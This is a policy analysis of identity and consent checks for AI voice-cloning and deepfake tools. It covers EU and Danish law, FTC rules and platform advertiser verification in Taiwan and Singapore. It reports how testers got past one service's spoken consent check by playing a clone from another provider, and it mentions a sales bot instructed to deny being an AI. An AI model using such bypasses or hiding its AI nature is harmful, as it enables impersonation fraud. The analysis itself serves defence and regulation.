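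The Commission's examples of deep fakes include a podcast in its presenters' cloned voices, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff, and an advertising image that misleads buyers by making a product look more appealing than it is. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* points out that the legal concept is considerably wider than the everyday term, which suggests impersonation, deception or malice. A definition this broad is easier to defend for a label than for an identity check, because a service that used it as a trigger would have to ask for identification from someone who made a hamburger look bigger in an advertisement.

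Article 50 of the Act sets out four duties, three of which bear on impersonation. Companies that provide interactive AI must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. People and organisations that use AI professionally, whom the Act calls "deployers", must disclose deep fakes in a way the audience can see or hear. Someone who makes a deep fake for purely personal purposes is not a deployer.

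These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, except that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the timetable, gave generative systems already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the same December date for new prohibitions, which it summarises as covering non-consensual deepfakes and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, and adds that deepfakes made before August 2 need no retroactive label. The longer postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* shows.

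Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still have to disclose a deep fake, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so if the audience could be unsure whether a clip is satire, the ordinary labelling duty applies. To judge this, the Commission suggests looking at the work's style, where people encounter it and what they expect there. A comedian about to post a video can weigh all three, but the AI service that generated it may know only the style.

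Article 50 does not oblige anyone to find out who made a deep fake or whether the person in it agreed. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* reports that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for marking.

### Denmark's bill and other rights over a likeness

Denmark's approach starts with consent. In October 2026, its government introduced a bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes, following a broad political agreement in June 2025 (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026).

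Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* describes two new sections in the version sent out for consultation in July 2025. One would prohibit making deepfakes of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent, and the other would do the same for artists' performances. The first covers everyone, and the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) extends it to foreign nationals. Protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), and people would enforce it mainly by having platforms remove illegal imitations under the EU's Digital Services Act.

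The bill's start date has slipped twice, from March 31, 2026 to July 1 and then beyond. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Cyprus's parliament created a similar right first, in March 2026, and Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* notes that the Cypriot law uses the AI Act's definition of a deep fake.

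The Danish exception for satire is more generous than the EU's. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules deepfakes* (2026) explains that the draft would not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exception does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews describes a similar exception and limit in the October bill.

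Labelling rules can undermine consent rules. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the European Commission raised this concern about the Danish draft, which protected people only where an imitation was likely to cause confusion. A properly labelled deepfake might confuse nobody, so the person it imitated could lose the protection. A know-your-user rule that waived the check for anyone who promised a label would have the same problem, and would not help the narrator whose publisher credits "a synthetic voice".

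These laws also apply at different moments. The Danish draft covers making an imitation available to the public, so it would probably not cover Tom's call to his father. German law, as DLA Piper describes it, requires consent before someone distributes or publicly displays a person's image. In Spain, an unauthorised manipulation can be unlawful even if nobody publishes it. An identity check at the AI service would happen before publication, when only the Spanish rule of the three could apply.

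### Seven hard cases

A broad trigger would require a check whenever the output uses a real person's likeness. A narrow trigger would require one only if there is also a sign of deception, such as an instruction to hide the use of AI, a script in which the person asks for money, or a live call to someone who doesn't know the voice is synthetic. The table shows how each trigger would treat seven cases.

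| Case | Broad trigger: any real person's likeness | Narrow trigger: likeness plus signs of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Parody of a politician | Check, and the politician may well refuse | No check if the joke is plain; unclear if it looks like news |
| Film dubbing in the actor's own voice | Check, which the actor's contract should satisfy | No check |
| Patient restoring a lost voice | Check, which the patient may be unable to complete | Usually no check, but a phone call could set one off |
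| Dead relative | Check, but someone must decide who can consent | No check in private; check if the voice contacts others unawares |
| Invented voice that resembles an actress | Depends how close a resemblance counts | Check only if the user passes it off as hers |
| Simulated phishing call in an executive's voice | Check, which the company can pass | Check, which the company can pass |
| Sales bot with a human name | No check | No check |

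The main danger of the broad trigger is that, if passing the check requires consent, politicians can veto parodies of themselves. The Danish and EU approaches avoid this, but they depend on someone recognising satire. The Commission gives the easy example of a manipulated image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. A deadpan fake speech would be harder to classify, because it might look like satire on a comedian's channel but like news once a stranger has reposted it. The Commission doesn't expect deployers to answer for reposts beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee.

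Dubbing looks easier because film companies already sign contracts with actors. A studio that wants to dub an actor's voice into Polish can show the cloning service a contract that covers synthetic dubbing, and one check can serve for the whole film. The narrow trigger would not require even that check, because a dubbed film involves no request for money and no live call. But it would also exempt a studio whose contract covered only the original English performance, and the actor would have to discover the Polish version and complain.

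A patient who has lost her speech to illness and wants to rebuild her voice from old family videos is the strongest case against applying the broad trigger mechanically. OpenAI's consent check requires a spoken sentence, which she can't provide, so she would need another route, perhaps a live video check in which she types her agreement. Under the narrow trigger, she wouldn't face a check until she phoned her bank to ask for a transfer. That live call in a cloned voice would look like fraud, even though the voice and the money are both hers.

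A dead relative can't provide a new recording, so a service would need to know whose permission counts. The law varies by country. According to DLA Piper, in Germany the closest relatives can enforce a person's image rights for ten years after death, while in Spain protection lasts 80 years. Italy requires consent from the spouse and children or, if there are none, from parents and siblings. A son who clones his mother's voice to hear her read a bedtime story harms few people, and the AI Act would not treat him as a deployer. If he used the voice to call his sister about the will without telling her it was synthetic, the narrow trigger would apply too.

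A user who invents a voice doesn't upload a recording that could trigger an identity check, so the service would have to compare the generated voice with known voices and choose a similarity threshold. A low threshold would stop an actress who simply sounds like a famous one, while a high threshold would let users adjust the pitch until the voice passed. Sharma and colleagues note that stars such as Scarlett Johansson may have legal recourse and cooperation from platforms, while less famous voice actors and internet personalities may face disproportionate risks. Matching against a library of famous voices would widen that gap in protection.

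In a simulated phishing call, a company might clone its finance director's voice, call the accounts department and see who makes the payment. Both triggers should apply to this deliberate deception, because an outsider could claim to be running a test as cover for a theft. The service should allow the call once it has confirmed that the director agreed and that the company ordered the test. Article 50 is less suited to such tests, because the Commission lists an exception for deep fakes used in law enforcement and a lighter regime for art and satire, and a private security test seems to fit neither. On its face, the article would require the company to tell its employees that the voice was fake, which would ruin the test.

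Neither trigger applies to the sales bot, because "Emma" does not use a real person's name, face or voice. The bot can still pass for a human. No further check is needed if it starts by telling customers that it is an AI, as Article 50 generally requires. But if its operator has told it to deny being an AI, the service needs to know who the operator is. A separate trigger should therefore cover operators who conceal that their bot is an AI, which the service can sometimes detect from their instructions.

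### The case for each trigger

The broad trigger is easy to apply because it depends only on whether there was an upload. Users can predict when they will face a check, and the service doesn't have to decide whether something is funny. The trigger also protects people like the narrator, whose voices others exploit without deceiving anyone. But it burdens honest users like the podcaster and the patient, and speakers with good reasons to stay anonymous.

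The narrow trigger spares most of them, but it requires the service to judge a request's purpose. Impersonators can learn which signs the service looks for and send the request for money by another route. Honest users may not know why the service stopped them. Rules that depend on judging content can also run into legal trouble. Abbas and colleagues report that courts in India and Mongolia have invalidated measures for determining what is true. Those measures differ from a company's decision about whether to clone a voice, but the company would face a similar complaint if it had to decide which political jokes were obvious enough as jokes.

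Which uses should trigger a check depends partly on what the check involves. A podcaster cloning their own voice could pass in seconds by reading one sentence aloud, so a service could reasonably ask this of everyone who clones a voice from a recording, provided it offered an alternative for people who cannot speak. Requiring a passport from all of them would be much harder to justify, but the service could reserve that for requests that show signs of deception, including those without an uploaded recording.

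The athletic director's case favours checking for consent at upload. A fabricated recording of racist remarks needs no live call or request for money, so the narrow trigger could easily have missed it. The director would have found it much harder to get past a prompt to have the principal read a sentence aloud. Satirists would need an exemption from that check, perhaps in return for clearly labelling their work, and the service would then have to decide who was a satirist.

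## What providers of AI tools would have to do

Suppose a small museum wants its audio guide to speak in the voice of Leonard, a curator who retired last year. Marta, who runs the guide, has a recording of one of his lectures and an account with a voice-cloning service. A full know-your-user procedure would handle her request in eight steps. Some companies already use most of these steps individually, but they rarely combine them all.

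| Step | Data the service needs | Likely failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise the trigger | The uploaded recording, or a prompt that names someone | The user builds the voice from a description instead | Interrupts honest users too |
| 2. Ask for the purpose | A short written statement | The user lies or stays vague | Staff time, if anyone reads it |
| 3. Verify the user | Name, payment card, sometimes an identity document or proof of employment | Stolen identity or shared login | Checking fees, and customers who give up |
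| 4. Check consent | A fresh recording of the person imitated, or a signed agreement | A forgery passes, or a genuine speaker fails | Reaching that person, and staff for exceptions |
| 5. Issue a limited permission | User, voice, purpose, end date | Terms so broad that they exclude nothing | A new request for every new use |
| 6. Mark and log the output | Watermark, audio fingerprint, account and permission numbers | The mark wears off, or the log is gone when someone needs it | Storage, and records worth stealing |
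| 7. Watch for departures | Scripts and patterns of use | False alarms, or slow drift that nobody notices | Screening every script |
| 8. Handle complaints, revocation and legal requests | The disputed clip, proof of who is complaining, any court order | An impostor gets a legitimate clone shut down | Support and legal staff |

### From the upload to the consent check

Marta's upload is enough to start the procedure. Services that take typed requests also have to check them for names, because a user can ask for a famous voice without supplying a recording. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) proposes that services screen prompts for attempts to imitate specific people and scan uploads for material the user has no right to. A scan won't recognise Leonard's lecture, though, so the service has to ask the user about it.

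The service first asks Marta what the clone is for. She writes that it will narrate the guide to the permanent collection, in English and Polish, until the end of 2028. Respeecher, a voice-cloning company that sells to film and games studios, asks a similar question on its request form. Microsoft makes customers apply before they can build a custom voice and approves them only for particular uses. Marta's service can't confirm her answer, and a fraudster would write something equally innocent, but the service can compare later scripts with what she wrote.

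Next the service has to establish who Marta is. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, recommends collecting names, email addresses and credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025) presented this and the group's other recommendations to a Senate subcommittee. A card would not show that Marta works for the museum, so the service could confirm that by writing to an address on the museum's domain or asking a named manager. If she left in the spring, the permission would then stay with the museum, and the service could close her login.

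The provider then has to check that Leonard consents. The check must establish that the speaker has just read the words on the screen and that their voice matches the one in the lecture. Software that accepts any words, as Speechify's reportedly did, would let Marta play another part of the lecture into the microphone. If the sentence were the same every time, she could reuse an old recording of Leonard reading it, which is why Consumer Reports recommends a unique script. And if the software didn't compare voices, she could read the sentence herself.

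The sentence could also limit what the voice will say, which OpenAI's and Microsoft's consent statements do not. If Leonard reads aloud that the museum may use a copy of his voice for its audio guide until the end of 2028, the service can copy those terms into the permission.

All this assumes that Leonard is reachable and can speak. If he is in hospital, the provider's staff will have to examine a signed agreement instead. Respeecher requires a signed agreement for every voice, and warns that a clone involves extra security checks and developers' time and "may be costly". A service that charges $5 a month could hardly check agreements by hand for every customer, but it could for the few who can't use the automatic check.

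### After the service makes the clone

The permission is a record that the software checks whenever someone asks for speech in Leonard's voice. It lists the accounts that may submit scripts, the guide the scripts are for, the two languages and the end date. Its wording matters because if Marta had asked for "museum communications", the permission would cover a fundraising call.

Such limits work only while the voice model stays on the provider's servers. Bukingolts points out that some websites let users make a text-to-speech model from sample files and share it. If Marta could download Leonard's voice as a file, the service could no longer enforce the end date, and Leonard could not effectively withdraw his consent.

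Each time someone generates speech with the clone, the service adds an inaudible watermark and logs the time, the account, the permission and a fingerprint (a short code computed from the audio). Consumer Reports also wants companies to offer a tool that recognises their own output. ElevenLabs had one in June 2024, when journalists uploaded a clone they had made with its service. The tool gave a 98 per cent probability that the voice came from ElevenLabs, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. That test used a single clean file, so it shows little about how the tool would handle a recording of a phone call. Still, someone who found a fake of Leonard online could use such a tool to work out which company to complain to, which is otherwise very hard for an ordinary person.

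Consumer Reports recommends "semantic guardrails", filters that automatically block phrases common in scams. If the museum's account submitted a script in which Leonard asks donors to send their gifts to a new bank account, a decent filter would stop it. The filter would probably miss a script in which Leonard endorses a candidate for mayor. The service could catch that only by comparing the script with Marta's stated purpose.

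Both methods produce false alarms. For example, a display about forgery might have Leonard read out a swindler's letter that includes bank details. Closing the account over that would be unreasonable, so the service also needs milder responses. Bukingolts suggests measures including warnings, extra confirmations, consent verification and usage limits for high-risk situations. The service might require one more click from Marta for the swindler's letter, while the appeal to donors would justify a pause and a call to the museum's director.

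A year later Leonard falls out with the museum and withdraws his consent. The service can stop generating new speech immediately, but it cannot recall the audio already on the museum's handsets, so the original agreement should have settled what happens to finished recordings. The service also has to confirm that the request comes from Leonard, which it could do by having him read another sentence aloud. Otherwise, anyone with a grudge could silence the guide by impersonating him.

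Complaints are harder to handle when the person imitated never took part in a consent check. LOVO, another cloning company, had a form for the voice owner's contact details when Proof News tested it, so it could in principle have notified the owner. But the form was optional, and a fraudster could enter his own address. A service that removed every clone on request would be open to dishonest requests. Brookman raises this problem about a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, which had no procedure for the affected speaker to contest a takedown and set the penalty for dishonest requests as low as $5,000. He thought rich and powerful people would happily pay that to remove something they disliked. Marta should therefore get a chance to answer a complaint, but in an apparent fraud the service should suspend the voice before hearing from her.

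If the police bring a court order about a particular recording, the service can match the recording's fingerprint to a log entry and the entry to an account. It should hand over only the records the order covers, not records of everything the museum has had Leonard say.

### What two tests of voice-cloning tools found

Proof News tested eight tools in June 2024 by trying to clone an identifiable person's voice. ElevenLabs' $5-a-month version, Speechify, PlayHT, LOVO and VoCloner required little or nothing beyond a declaration or acceptance of their terms. Descript and Veed had users read a script and checked a transcript of the reading, but Proof News got past this by using a voice clone from another company to read the script. Only Respeecher seemed to verify permission to clone a voice. ElevenLabs had a voice check only in its professional version, which cost $99 a month.

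Consumer Reports ran a similar test and published it in March 2025 (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). It chose six free or cheap products with different safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. This was easy with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which relied on a ticked box or a similar declaration. Only Descript and Resemble AI took a technical step to confirm consent, by making the customer speak a specific phrase first.

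The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked customers only for a name, an email address, or both. Descript did check the voice, but the other three had weak checks on both the customer and the voice. ElevenLabs asked for more about the customer but didn't check the voice. Only Resemble AI did something about both, which is the minimum that a know-your-user rule would require.

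Consumer Reports picked the six companies partly for variety, so two in six is not an estimate for the whole market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on what companies reported about themselves, and that some did not reply. The cloning attempts did not depend on those reports, however, and all four companies that failed had also relied on declarations when Proof News tested them nine months earlier.

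Biometric Update's *Hi mom its me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* reports that ElevenLabs responded to the test by pointing to its voice check and its blocklist of public figures' voices. That list had grown from American and British election candidates in 2024 to hundreds of public figures. Speechify had added a script for users to read by the time of the Consumer Federation of America's 2026 complaint, but did not enforce it.

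OpenAI took a more complete approach when it launched its Sora video app in September 2025. As a consent check, users who chose to enrol had to record themselves speaking on video before the app would put their likeness in generated clips. They could then choose who else could use it and withdraw that access later.

### When a developer stands between the lab and the user

If Marta used an audio-guide app whose developer rents the voice model from a lab, the developer would know who she is, but the lab would control the software that copies Leonard's voice.

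LOVO's experience suggests that a consent clause in the lab's contract with the developer might achieve little on its own. LOVO's terms required users to have written consent from every identifiable person whose voice they cloned, but the software only required them to tick a box. A developer could sign the lab's clause with as little thought.

It would be more reliable for the lab to run the consent check itself, on a page that opens inside the app, and issue the permission. The model would not generate speech in any cloned voice unless the app's request included a valid permission number, so the developer could not skip the check, even by mistake. The developer would still have to verify Marta, and would send the lab a coded identifier for her with each request, as OpenAI already recommends.

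The contract would cover what the software can't enforce, such as how long the developer keeps its records and whether its resellers must accept the same duties. Consumer Reports also suggests that companies settle by contract who is liable for misuse. To audit the developer, the lab could ask for the evidence behind a random sample of accounts. It could also pose as a customer and try to clone an employee's voice, much as Consumer Reports did with the cloning companies.

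If an audit finds a problem, the lab can block one identifier, one voice or the whole app. Blocking the app would cut off every other museum that uses it, so a lab would be reluctant to do it over one bad customer. But if labs never blocked whole apps, a careless developer would have little to fear from the audits.

Know-your-user checks depend on the provider keeping the model on its own servers. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) lists what a provider can then do: limit who uses the model and how often, log and filter requests, update the model, conduct audits and cut people off. The paper contrasts this with DeepFaceLab, face-swapping software that people download and run themselves. Its makers can't monitor its use or withdraw it from anyone.

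Miotti and Wasil want governments to make the whole supply chain liable for negligence. Model developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, which the paper defines as realistic AI fakes made without consent. Companies that offer the models to users, and those that rent out computing power, would have to show that they had monitored how people used their services and restricted malicious users. Miotti and Wasil argue for starting with developers because a handful of companies build these models, while billions of people could use them.

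For voice cloning, that puts too much responsibility on the model's developer. Miotti and Wasil cite satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. A chip can measure its own speed, but the recording of Leonard's lecture doesn't show whether he agreed to the clone, so a developer can't train a voice model to refuse only the voices of people who haven't agreed. A company that rents out processors knows even less. The service that takes the upload is the first that can ask about consent, and the companies that supply it can help mainly by refusing to process requests that carry no permission.

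### Laws that already reach toolmakers, and some that nearly did

No jurisdiction in the table requires all eight steps.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it would require of a toolmaker | What the toolmaker must know to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules | In force since January 2023 | Verify users' real identities, and remind them to get separate consent before editing a face or voice | Nothing; the duties apply regardless |
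| FTC Impersonation Rule | In force since April 2024 | No specific duty; it bans posing as a government body or business | Does not arise |
| FTC proposal on suppliers | Shelved in December 2024 | Not supply goods or services for unlawful impersonation | That customers will use them this way, or have reason to know it |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Not offer a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation | Depends on the tool's purpose or function |
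| NO FAKES Act | A bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | Not offer a tool designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of identified people | Depends mainly on the tool's design, with a broad exemption |
| Miotti and Wasil's proposal | Published in 2024 | Take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes | Nothing; negligence is enough |

China's rules cover both the user's identity and the consent of the person imitated, but they differ from a know-your-user rule. Services must check the identity of users in general, whatever they make, using details such as a mobile number or national identity number. In China, Marta would have had to prove who she was even to make a cartoon. The user is responsible for getting consent, so the service could have cloned Leonard without hearing from him.

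Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act allows people to sue toolmakers directly if a tool's primary purpose is unauthorised copying. This test suits a website that sells clones of famous singers. But a general cloning service that never checks consent might successfully argue that unauthorised copying is not its primary purpose, because most of its customers copy their own voices or have permission.

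The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas. Miotti and Wasil describe an early draft, from October 2023, that made companies liable for creating or distributing an unauthorised replica. By May 2025 the bill included a safe harbour for toolmakers that Brookman called "unduly broad" because it exempted them in all but very narrow circumstances. This worried him more because the bill would also override many state laws. If Congress passed it in that form, toolmakers could have fewer duties than some states now impose.

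### The FTC's attempt to cover suppliers

The FTC has come closest to imposing a general duty on toolmakers in the United States, but has set it aside twice. Its 2022 proposal to ban the impersonation of governments and businesses included a clause against providing the "means and instrumentalities" for it. The commission's example was someone who doesn't impersonate anyone but sells fake tax-agent badges that others can use to do so. Commenters worried that the clause could also apply to companies that didn't know what their customers were doing, and the FTC left it out of the final rule.

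On the day the FTC published its ban on impersonating government and businesses, it proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). It also again proposed making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for unlawful impersonation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, cited voice cloning as a reason for expanding the rule.

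The technology industry objected mostly to the supplier clause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association supported a ban on impersonating individuals, according to the Federal Register (2024). But the association, the Consumer Technology Association and TechNet questioned whether the supplier clause would oblige companies to act against misuse, how much that would cost, and whether the clause would discourage useful products. Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's argument that the clause would create no compliance costs because supplying the means of deception was already illegal under the FTC Act.

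The industry had the better argument about costs, because a company can't act on what it has reason to know unless it pays for someone to look. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier clause "at this time", which left these disputes unresolved. It kept its proposal on impersonating individuals and scheduled a hearing for January 2025.

The final rule therefore covers a fraudster who poses as Leonard to speak for the museum, but not the service that cloned his voice. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that the FTC had won more than $80 million in redress for consumers since the rule took effect. In September 2026, the commission asked for comments on whether the rule should address online platforms (FTC, 2026). *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (McDermott, 2026) describes the focus as advertising systems that help impersonation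 scams reach consumers.

### How much a toolmaker should have to know

Much of the argument over the supplier clause was about the phrase "reason to know". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), a comment from a privacy research group, compares it with two alternatives. Under an actual-knowledge standard, a company would be liable only if it knew of the impersonation or deliberately ignored it. Under a narrower version, it would be liable only if it acted in bad faith by playing an active part.

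A cloning service whose only safeguard is a ticked box would almost certainly not be liable under the bad-faith version. Under an actual-knowledge standard, it would probably be safe until someone complained, which gives it a reason not to ask questions. The FTC's telemarketing rule weakens that incentive by also covering anyone who "consciously avoids knowing" about a violation. Under a "reason to know" standard, the service might be liable from the start, because news reports and product tests have shown how people misuse such tools.

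The Future of Privacy Forum asked the FTC whether a company would have "reason to know" of impersonation merely because it offers a type of service prone to it, and whether a user's report would amount to actual knowledge. Companies would need both answers to decide what to build, but the FTC shelved the proposed clause without answering either question.

A know-your-user rule could avoid much of this by specifying the checks. It could have required Marta's service to ask Leonard to read a unique sentence and to compare his voice with the lecture. Nobody would then need to work out what the service's managers suspected. But a service could run the cheapest check the wording allowed and then ignore obvious fraud. To prevent that, the rule would still need some version of a knowledge standard for what happens after the check, for example when complaints arrive.

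### The objection that toolmakers can't verify purpose

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that AI developers may be unable to foresee every harmful use of their tools, and that any standard requiring companies to anticipate misuse will make them collect more data about their users or monitor those users more closely.

Marta's service can still check whether Leonard agreed to be copied, because he can confirm it in a minute. It can't check Marta's purpose the same way, since that concerns what she'll do next year. Even if a company can't predict fraud, it can at least refuse to copy people without their consent.

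American law has a precedent for this that predates voice cloning. Qchex ran a website where customers could create cheques drawn on any bank account number they typed in. Brookman recounts that, although Qchex could not have known what each cheque was for, the FTC successfully sued the company because it had no reasonable safeguards to ensure that customers controlled the accounts. A voice-cloning service that accepts any voice is in much the same position.

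Brookman adds that this isn't strict liability. The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices applies to substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Companies therefore have to take cost-effective precautions, and to do more when a product is especially likely to cause harm. By that reasoning, the maker of a voice-cloning tool has heavier duties than the maker of a general chatbot, who would have to anticipate a far wider range of abuses. The FTC has not applied this reasoning consistently. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of generating fake reviews.

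Companies that check consent also object to those that don't. When Proof News used another company's voice clone to get past Veed's consent script, Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, replied that nobody intent on harm would bother, because they would already have the cloned voice from the other tool. His reply is a good argument for applying the same requirement to every provider. As long as some services accept a ticked box, careful companies do the work of checking while impersonators go elsewhere.

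A consent check can't help when a caller uses a stock voice and claims to be from the tax office. The service would have to spot the claim in the script and then ask the user to prove they work there, through an official email address or a contact who can confirm it. If the script presents the voice as an invented woman looking for love, the service could rely only on the user's identity, the stated purpose and any signs of fraud in later scripts.

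## What platforms and telephone networks would have to do

Suppose a fraudster uses software on his own computer to make a video in which a well-known economist recommends a trading website. No AI company gets a chance to ask whether the economist consented. But the fraudster still has to reach viewers, and he may buy advertising on a social network to do so. The network usually can't tell which tool made the video, but it learns the name on the page that posts it, the card used to pay for the ad, the link in the ad and the audience it reaches. An AI service seldom learns any of these.

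A know-your-user rule for platforms would have to depend on what users claim and how they reach people. Such a rule would also cover cases that a consent check can't, such as a caller who uses a stock voice and says he is from the tax office.

| Channel | Trigger | What the platform would verify | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Any paid advertisement, with more checks for financial offers and well-known faces | The advertiser, the payer, and any licence or permission | Taiwan's and Singapore's rules |
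| Accounts | A profile that uses a real person's or organisation's identity | That the holder is that person or may act for them | Singapore's orders to Meta |
| Business texts | Any business that texts customers or staff | The sender and the purpose | US text registration |
| Business calls | Automated calls, or calls that display an organisation's name | The caller, the number and the purpose | US caller authentication, for the number only |

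### Who places the advertisement and who pays

Most advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have needed only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, plus a name and birthdate that may go unchecked. An advertiser Meta bans can sign up again. Reuters described this weakness in a series on Meta's internal documents, which the Pulitzer Prizes collected in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70 per cent of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

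Checking the account holder's identity documents would not be enough, because advertisers often buy through agencies. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz used resellers to place advertisements asking people whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week. The resellers, some of them listed in Meta's partner directory, charged him $30 or less to sign up and gave him accounts linked to other agencies. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements. Meta would have learned nothing about Horwitz by checking the passport of the agency's director, just as an AI lab learns nothing about the people who use a developer's app by checking the developer's passport.

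A platform can deal with this by verifying both the business an ad promotes and whoever pays for it. According to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026), Meta announced such a requirement for campaigns aimed at Thailand in October 2025, and the results appear in its public ad library.

Sellers of financial products often need a licence, so a platform can check their authority to sell as well as their identity. *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026) reports that by January 31, 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers against government-issued records and block advertisements from financial firms that have no licence in Singapore. Two days later, experts told Chee (2026) that they expected a large effect but warned that scammers could pose as representatives of companies whose advertisements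 were genuine.

Advertisements that show public figures need another check, in which the platform compares the faces in a video with pictures of people whom fraudsters often imitate. PPC Land reports that facial recognition more than doubled the volume of fraudulent advertisements Meta detected in tests. But a match shows only that the person seems to be in the video, and a newspaper's advertisement for a real interview would also produce a match. The platform would have to ask the advertiser what right it had to use the person's face, and allow news and satire without that person's permission.

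### Taiwan, Singapore and the advertisements that moved

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. Its regulators were unhappy with Meta's response, so in 2024 they extended the duty to all advertisers. Meta staff wrote that each unverified scam advertisement could bring a fine of $180,000, and calculated that total fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Meta rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that over the following year stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent and those involving impersonation by 94 per cent.

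In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent, a much smaller effect than the ministry reported. The two results are compatible because the ministry was describing a year in which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's advertisements, opened a reporting portal for citizens and set up partnerships with companies to detect scams. Meta's figure is closer to the effect of the identity check alone, but it is the best result from the tests, and Meta had a financial interest in avoiding the rule.

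Some of the advertising also moved to other countries. Advertisers on Meta can choose several countries at once, so when the rule blocked an advertisement in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in the others. Staff wrote that revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would follow. Part of Taiwan's fall of 94 or 96 per cent was therefore fraud that moved to other countries, although Reuters gives no figure for how much. Meta could have reduced this without waiting for other governments by holding an advertisement everywhere once it failed a check in one country.

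Singapore's government let Facebook verify only some advertisers in the second half of 2024, but after reports of scam advertisements rose by 12 per cent, it required all advertisers to verify their identities by the end of June 2025, according to The Star's *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (2025).

Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams* reports that scam cases on the services Singapore regulates most closely (those of Meta, Carousell, Telegram, WeChat and TikTok) fell by 36.5 per cent, from 31,184 in 2024 to 19,787 in 2025. All reported scam cases fell from 51,501 to 37,308, which implies a fall of about 14 per cent outside those services. The larger fall on the regulated services is encouraging, but their codes of practice required more than advertiser checks, so other measures may explain part of it. Facebook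 alone still accounted for about 18 per cent of the country's scam cases in 2025.

Counts of scam advertisements can also mislead. Japanese regulators judged Meta partly by searching its advertisement library, so Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the frauds they found. In the last four days of the effort they found none. Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared. Stone said this was not misleading, since the advertisements also disappeared from the platform. But a regulator would learn more from a random sample of the advertisements users saw, because those searches cover the part of the platform that Meta cleaned most thoroughly.

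### Accounts that borrow a name or a face

A fraudster can also open a free account in the economist's name and write to her followers, without buying an advertisement. In a December 2024 presentation, Meta estimated that its users encountered 15 billion scam advertisements and 22 billion scam attempts outside paid advertising every day.

Singapore has gone furthest in making a platform look for such accounts. In September 2025, an order gave Meta six days to put in place measures against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated key government office holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). The ministry's notice of a second order (2026) says that these scams became less common, but that the scammers switched to impersonating people the first order did not cover. In January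 2026 the police extended the duty to other office holders and to people they considered at high risk, including anyone whose impersonation had led to a police report. Meta also had to introduce facial recognition for "notable" Facebook users by the end of June.

Scammers can always move on to someone who isn't on the list, however long it gets. Under a general duty, anyone who claimed a particular identity would have to support the claim. Platforms couldn't check every John Smith, but they could check a new profile that copies the name and picture of an existing one or claims to speak for a bank. An account labelled as a parody would not need the approval of the person it parodies, because it would not be claiming to be that person.

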